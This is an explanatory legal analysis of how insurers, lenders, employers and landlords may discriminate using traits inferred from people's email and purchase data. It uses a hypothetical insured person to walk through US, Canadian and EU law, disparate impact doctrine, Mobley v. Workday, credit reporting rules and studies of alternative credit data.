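Suppose Dana lives in Colorado, and her life insurer charges her $420 after buying a score based on her pharmacy receipts and clinic reminder. Colorado's law covers individual life insurance, purchasing habits, and scores that another company has derived from those habits, which gives her a good case so far.

Her claim is difficult because the list of traits includes disability but not genetic status. Dana is healthy, so she would struggle to argue that a possible gene variant is a disability. She might do better with a claim based on ethnic origin. If the variant is in BRCA1 or BRCA2, a surcharge on people with clinic reminders could fall more heavily on people of Ashkenazi Jewish descent. Harmful variants in these genes are much more common among them, and about one in 40 carries one.

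The insurer would then dispute the third condition. People with a reminder cost the insurer 420 on average and pay 420, so the negative outcome doesn't obviously exceed the correlation with losses. This holds even if Dana is one of the 20 people with a reminder who are not carriers, because the law compares groups, not individuals. Her claim probably fails here unless the state rejects correlations that exist only because of a protected trait.

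Dana would also struggle to prove any of this. The insurer doesn't yet have to report test results, its framework only has to address race, and she can't use the Division's documents in a private lawsuit. Her best option is to complain to the insurer, which has to give customers enough information to take "meaningful action" against an adverse decision. She can then take the answer to the Division, which can investigate.

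If Dana lived in Canada, where the law does cover genetic test results, a criminal case would still probably fail. Her insurer never demanded a test or asked for a result, and there is no result in her mailbox. "Likely carrier" was inferred from receipts and a reminder, not from a test that analyses DNA, so it probably falls outside the law's definition of a genetic test. Even an email from her mother containing the mother's own positive result might not help, because the ban on using results covers those of "the individual". The answer would be different if a laboratory had emailed Dana her own result and the insurer had used it without her written consent.

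Provincial human rights law might offer her more protection. Ontario's Human Rights Code covers people who are wrongly believed to have a disability, so Dana could argue that the insurer had treated her as if she were ill. The Code lets life insurers distinguish by disability on "reasonable and bona fide grounds". In a 1992 case about higher car premiums for young men, the Supreme Court of Canada said that such grounds require a sound and accepted insurance practice and the lack of a practical alternative. Dana's insurer would have difficulty showing that using clues from a customer's email is accepted practice, or that it has no practical alternative, when its competitors sell life insurance without doing so. Dana would find it harder to persuade a tribunal that a suspected gene variant counts as a disability before it has made anyone ill.

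## Applying credit, employment and housing rules

An insurer can often defend a price by showing that it matches expected costs. Lenders, employers and landlords usually have to meet broader anti-discrimination laws. Dana's rights would depend on which of them used information from her mailbox, because the main US federal laws cover different traits.

| Decision-maker | Protected traits a mailbox could reveal | Gaps |
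|---|---|---|
| Lender | Race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, income from public assistance | Disability and genetic status, except that housing law covers disability in mortgages |
| Employer | Race, religion, national origin, sex, pregnancy, age from 40, disability, genetic information | Employers with fewer than 15 staff, or 20 for age, are mostly exempt |
| Landlord | Race, religion, national origin, sex, disability, having children | Age, marital status and genetic status; some small landlords are exempt |

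State and local laws often add traits and cover smaller companies.

### Intent, unequal effect or a missing notice

To prove disparate treatment, a person has to show that the decision-maker acted because of the trait. A log that reads "probably pregnant, do not interview" would be strong evidence. Few applicants will find such a log, so they usually have to show that the company treated similar people without the trait better or gave a false reason for its decision.

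A wrong inference can still support a discrimination claim, because US disability law protects people whom an employer or landlord wrongly believes to be disabled. If an employer rejected an applicant because an AI assistant mistook a neighbour's prescription for the applicant's, the employer couldn't defend itself by proving that the applicant was healthy.

Dana would be in a stronger position against an employer than against her life insurer. An employer that deliberately rejected her over the clinic reminder would probably violate the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, whatever it concluded about her genes. A rejection over her pharmacy receipts is a less clear case, because they don't mention genetics. Since the Act excludes disparate impact claims, she would have to prove that the employer acted because of genetic information.

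A disparate impact claim normally requires data on how a practice affected a whole group, which Dana can't collect from her own rejection letter.

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires lenders to give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision or tell them how to ask for those reasons. The reasons must be specific, so "your score was too low" is not enough. An applicant can complain about a missing or vague notice without proving discrimination, which is often harder to prove. A proper answer might also reveal that the lender used information from their email.

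### The steps of a disparate impact claim

Suppose an employer buys a "reliability score" based on applicants' emails. Of 1,000 applicants, 200 are disabled. The score lets through 60 of them and 400 of the other 800. The claim then has three steps:

1. The applicants identify the practice and show that it causes the disparity. Here, 30 per cent of disabled applicants pass, compared with 50 per cent of the others. The first rate is only 60 per cent of the second, well below the 80 per cent that US employment lawyers traditionally use as a warning sign.
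2. The employer shows that the score is related to the job and that the business needs it. A prediction of who will take sick leave might not be enough, since employers have to make reasonable adjustments for disabled staff.
3. The applicants can still win by showing that a less discriminatory method would serve the employer's purpose. For example, a skills test might find equally good staff while passing 90 of the disabled applicants and 370 of the others, or 45 and 46 per cent.

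Housing and lending claims have followed a similar sequence, although the wording of the business defence differs. In employment cases, disability law also covers a selection test that screens out an individual because of a disability, so one applicant may be able to sue without statistics about other applicants.

The first step is harder if the employer combines the score with interviews and references, because the applicants have to show that the score caused the disparity. It is harder still if the employer doesn't record how it used the score.

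### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14281. It told federal agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B* by the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the change. An agency can repeal its own rules and drop its own cases, but it can't repeal an act of Congress or overrule the Supreme Court. The order's effect therefore depends on whether the right to sue comes from a statute or an agency rule.

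| Area | Basis for disparate impact claims | Federal change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | ECOA, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether it allows them | The consumer finance regulator removed them from its rules | Final, and in court |
| Housing | The Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court read it in 2015 | The housing department proposed to repeal its rules | Proposed in January 2026 |
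| Employment | Mainly an act of Congress that has named them since 1991 | The federal enforcement agency stopped pursuing them | Individuals can still sue |

**Credit** rules have changed most. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a final rule on 22 April 2026, effective 21 July. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the CFPB adopted the rule as proposed despite about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. According to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the CFPB argues that the words "on the basis of" in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on discrimination don't refer to the effects of an action. The old rule relied on evidence that Congress had intended an effects test.

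A borrower can still ask a court to read ECOA as the CFPB did before its 2026 rule. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB. NCLC's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that two groups sued in Massachusetts on 29 October to overturn the change. This was the second such lawsuit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

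The new rule also narrows a ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. NCLC says the ban had stopped lenders from choosing not to market to Black communities. Narrowing it could matter if a lender uses an audience label to decide who sees an offer, because people who never see the offer have no rejection to challenge.

In **housing**, the US housing department (HUD) proposed on 14 January 2026 to remove its disparate impact regulations (HUD, 2026). *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026) reports that the change would leave the courts to set the test. It was still a proposal when *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (Lehman, 2026) described it in late April, so an assessor should check whether HUD has since adopted it. The Supreme Court's 2015 decision would stand even if HUD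 adopted the proposal.

For **employment**, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission decided in September 2025 to close its pending disparate impact cases. Workers can still sue, but they lose an agency that could investigate for free. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact in August 2026, Berry reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). The Justice Department had already removed disparate impact from rules for organisations that receive federal money, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

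Some states are taking the opposite approach. On 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in areas including housing, lending and employment, according to NFHA (2026), a fair housing group. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey still have strict rules, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The state had alleged that Earnest's underwriting model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at each applicant's college.

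Mortgage lenders have asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's rule, arguing that it pushes them towards race-conscious decisions (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The argument has some force if a company adjusts individual applicants' results by race, but it is weaker if the company only chooses the less harmful of two equally accurate models before anyone applies. A national lender that stops testing because of the federal change would still risk liability in states with such rules, and would face private claims if the courts reject the CFPB's reading.

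### Mobley v. Workday and the liability of suppliers

A company may blame its software supplier for a decision, while the supplier says the company made it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a court is considering whether job applicants can sue the supplier.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruitment software and got none of them. He says he sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within an hour. He sued Workday instead of the employers.

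In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), a July order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that a supplier can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated a traditional function to it, such as rejecting candidates. Lin imagines a supplier that knows its tool screens out everyone who went to a historically Black college, while the employers using it do not. If suppliers could not be liable, apparently nobody would be liable for that intentional discrimination. Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had meant to discriminate but let the disparate impact claims continue.

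In March 2026, Lin held that job applicants, not just employees, can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law, HR Dive reported. Bussing thinks commentators made too much of that order (*What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*).

The ruling of 22 June 2026 is more relevant to mailboxes. One plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, alleges that hiring tools can infer poor health from "medical-related leave, or patterns consistent with treatment and recovery". Lin let the claim go ahead, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood of Duane Morris. A mailbox could show those patterns in far more detail than a résumé. But the ruling doesn't establish that using them is illegal. According to the same article, Workday had disputed only whether the plaintiff was allowed to add the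 theory, not whether the allegations were sufficient.

Lin also held that Workday could be directly liable under California law for what it does from its headquarters there, even when applicants live elsewhere. In July, the court refused to let Workday appeal immediately over the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

No court has found that Workday's software discriminated. Workday calls the claims false and says its technology "looks only at job qualifications", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Software that does so could still discriminate by proxy, because a career gap can look like a job qualification and also reveal an illness.

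On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin not to let applicants sue as a group. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, but Workday argues that for most of them there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. It adds that applicants to 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features reported the same outcomes as applicants to nearly 500 that had not, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

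Such cases depend heavily on records that applicants don't have. Fagan thinks claimants are in the best position to look for less discriminatory alternatives, if they can get data for testing. But in the Workday case, the court ruled that attorney–client privilege protects the company's bias-testing data, as Law360 reported in June. Claimants may therefore have to run their own tests on whatever other data they can get.

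Tenants have made a similar argument. In 2023, a federal judge in Massachusetts let renters sue SafeRent, whose scores landlords used to screen applicants. SafeRent settled the following year for about $2.3 million without admitting fault. *Locked Out by Big Data* (Schneider, 2020) criticised an earlier HUD proposal to shield some landlords who relied on third-party algorithms. If landlords were shielded and courts also accepted that suppliers make no decisions, tenants could be left with nobody to sue.

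The agency theory would not usually apply to the maker of Dana's inbox assistant, because the assistant works for her. It might apply to a company that employers pay to read applicants' mailboxes and reject some of the applicants.

### When a seller of inferred traits must follow credit reporting law

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers much more than credit scores. A company is a consumer reporting agency if, usually for a fee, it regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. The reports must bear on matters such as a person's creditworthiness, character, "personal characteristics" or "mode of living". The information must also be used, expected to be used or collected to help decide whether the person qualifies for things like credit, insurance, a job or a tenancy.

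The label "likely carrier" easily counts as a personal characteristic, even if it is wrong. A newsletter-cleaning app that regularly sold such labels to insurers would probably be a consumer reporting agency, even if it called itself a technology company. If it sold only anonymous market research, it probably would not be.

Two earlier cases support this reading. In 2007, the FTC settled with Milliman and Ingenix, which sold people's prescription histories to insurers, after treating them as consumer reporting agencies. In 2012, Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle FTC charges over online profiles it had marketed to recruiters. The profiles could include a person's hobbies, ethnicity and religion. Spokeo had told users not to use the profiles for hiring, but the FTC did not accept that this exempted the company from the law.

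The FCRA does not cover some uses of personal information. A pharmacy that reports only its own dealings with Dana is not supplying a consumer report. When an employer searches its own mail system, there is no outside reporting agency for the law to regulate. The law probably doesn't cover an assistant that fills in a loan form for its user either, but it probably does cover a firm that lenders pay to score people using their email.

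If the FCRA applies, Dana gets several rights:

- A decision-maker that turns her down or charges her more because of a report has to tell her and name the agency.
- She can then get a free copy of her file from the agency within 60 days.
- If she disputes an item, the agency generally has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete anything that is inaccurate or that it can't verify.
- An employer needs her written permission before it obtains a report, and has to give her a copy before it acts on it.

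The law also restricts medical information. An agency generally needs the person's consent before including it in a report for an insurer, and lenders generally may not use it to decide who gets credit. A supplier might argue that its own inference is not medical information, so an assessor should also look at the receipts and letters behind the score.

Correction works better for facts than for predictions. Dana can show that a prescription was for her neighbour. She would find it much harder to dispute "80 per cent likely to be a carrier", because the figure may be right for people with similar data even if she has no variant. She would need to see the underlying items, then ask the agency to correct any errors and recalculate the score.

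Enforcement is also uneven. People can sue an agency that breaks its duties, but most courts don't let them sue a lender or insurer merely for failing to send the FCRA notice. In December 2024, the CFPB proposed a rule to make clear that the FCRA covers more data brokers, then withdrew it in May 2025. In January 2026, job applicants sued Eightfold, a hiring software company, claiming that its scores are consumer reports. If they win, applicants could inspect and dispute similar scores without first proving discrimination.

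### Automated decisions in the EU

EU law still recognises disparate impact, which it calls indirect discrimination, despite the US retreat from it. The traits covered vary by setting. In employment, they include race, sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation. In housing and credit, EU directives mainly cover race and sex, though national laws may add more.

The GDPR also limits solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In contract and consent cases, the person can ask for a human to step in and can contest the decision. Decisions based on special category data, such as health data, require explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. EU courts may treat pharmacy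 orders as health data, in which case a lender could not rely on contractual necessity alone to let a model reject Dana because of her receipts.

A company might try to avoid this limit by having a supplier calculate a score and an employee formally approve the decision. In December 2023, the CJEU ruled out much of this workaround in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A woman whose bank had refused her a loan asked SCHUFA about her score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and said that its customers, such as the bank, made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

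The reasoning resembles Lin's in the Workday case. If only the bank's final step counted as a decision, the company that knew how the score worked would owe no explanation, and the bank might not be able to give one. A supplier that sends lenders a score based on email could therefore count in law as making the decision. The ruling may not apply if a lender's employee seriously considers other evidence and often departs from the score.

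In February 2025, the Court added that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. A complicated formula is not enough, but the company could explain how different data would have changed the result. That is close to what Dana wants to know about her reminder.

### The EU AI Act and Colorado's replacement law

The EU's AI Act classifies systems as high-risk if companies use them to assess creditworthiness, recruit or manage workers, or assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. It doesn't list screening by private landlords. A lender that repurposes an inbox assistant to score applicants could take on the duties of a high-risk system's provider, although reading email doesn't by itself make an assistant high-risk.

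Those duties include managing risks, examining data for bias, keeping technical records and logs, and designing the system so that people can oversee it. Before using such systems for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, companies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights. People affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask for an explanation of the system's role in that decision.

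The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and an assessor should confirm the date in the Act's current text. The GDPR's limit on automated decisions already applies.

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on high-risk AI in 2024. It would have required companies to carry out impact assessments and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It never took effect, and its replacement, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, drops both duties. The replacement still requires companies to tell people about automated tools that materially influence important decisions, explain unfavourable results, let people correct wrong data and offer human review. This could help Dana find a mistaken receipt, but the company would not have to look for the proxy, so she would still have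 to rely on Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws to challenge it.

### Does alternative data widen access to credit?

Lenders have a good argument for looking beyond credit files. Someone who has always paid rent on time but has never borrowed may have no credit score, and a lender that can't assess them will often refuse to lend. More data could help recent immigrants and young people in particular. A ban on all new data would protect some people from discrimination by proxy, but it would also keep others from getting credit.

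Upstart, a US lending platform that uses data such as education and employment, reported results to the CFPB in 2019. Its model approved 27 per cent more applicants than a traditional model, and average interest rates for approved borrowers were 16 per cent lower. But Upstart ran the comparison itself, and the traditional model also lacked machine learning, so some of the gain could have come from machine learning rather than the extra data.

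In 2019, FinRegLab, a research organisation, studied six lenders that used cash-flow data, such as deposits and spending in a bank account. The data predicted repayment within demographic groups, which suggests that it was not just a proxy for race or sex. This result does not rule out that part of the effect comes from a protected trait, and neither does the similar check in the FTC's study of insurance scores.

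The closest evidence to email comes from Berg and colleagues (2020), who studied about 270,000 purchases at a German online shop that let customers pay later. They predicted who would default using simple traces, including the customer's device, email provider and time of purchase, and whether their name was in their email address. Given a random defaulter and a random customer who paid, the credit agency's score ranked the defaulter as riskier 68.3 per cent of the time, the traces 69.6 per cent, and both together 73.6 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

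The researchers did not read anyone's messages, and their result weakens the case for doing so. A few details the shop already held about its customers added as much information as a credit score, though some of these could also be proxies. An expensive phone suggests a high income, and a person's email provider may suggest their age.

None of these studies shows that reading a whole mailbox makes lending fairer or more accurate. The strongest evidence concerns bank transactions, which show income and bills directly. A mailbox contains some of the same facts in payslips and rent receipts, but it also contains emails from clinics, schools and congregations. A lender that wants to help people without a credit history could ask for the payslips, the rent receipts or temporary access to a bank account. Even bank records can reveal a donation to a mosque or a payment to a clinic, so the lender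 should take only totals for income, rent and other regular bills. If it still wants the rest of the mailbox, it should first show that the extra messages improve its predictions for people without a credit score, and that the improvement remains after it controls for protected traits.
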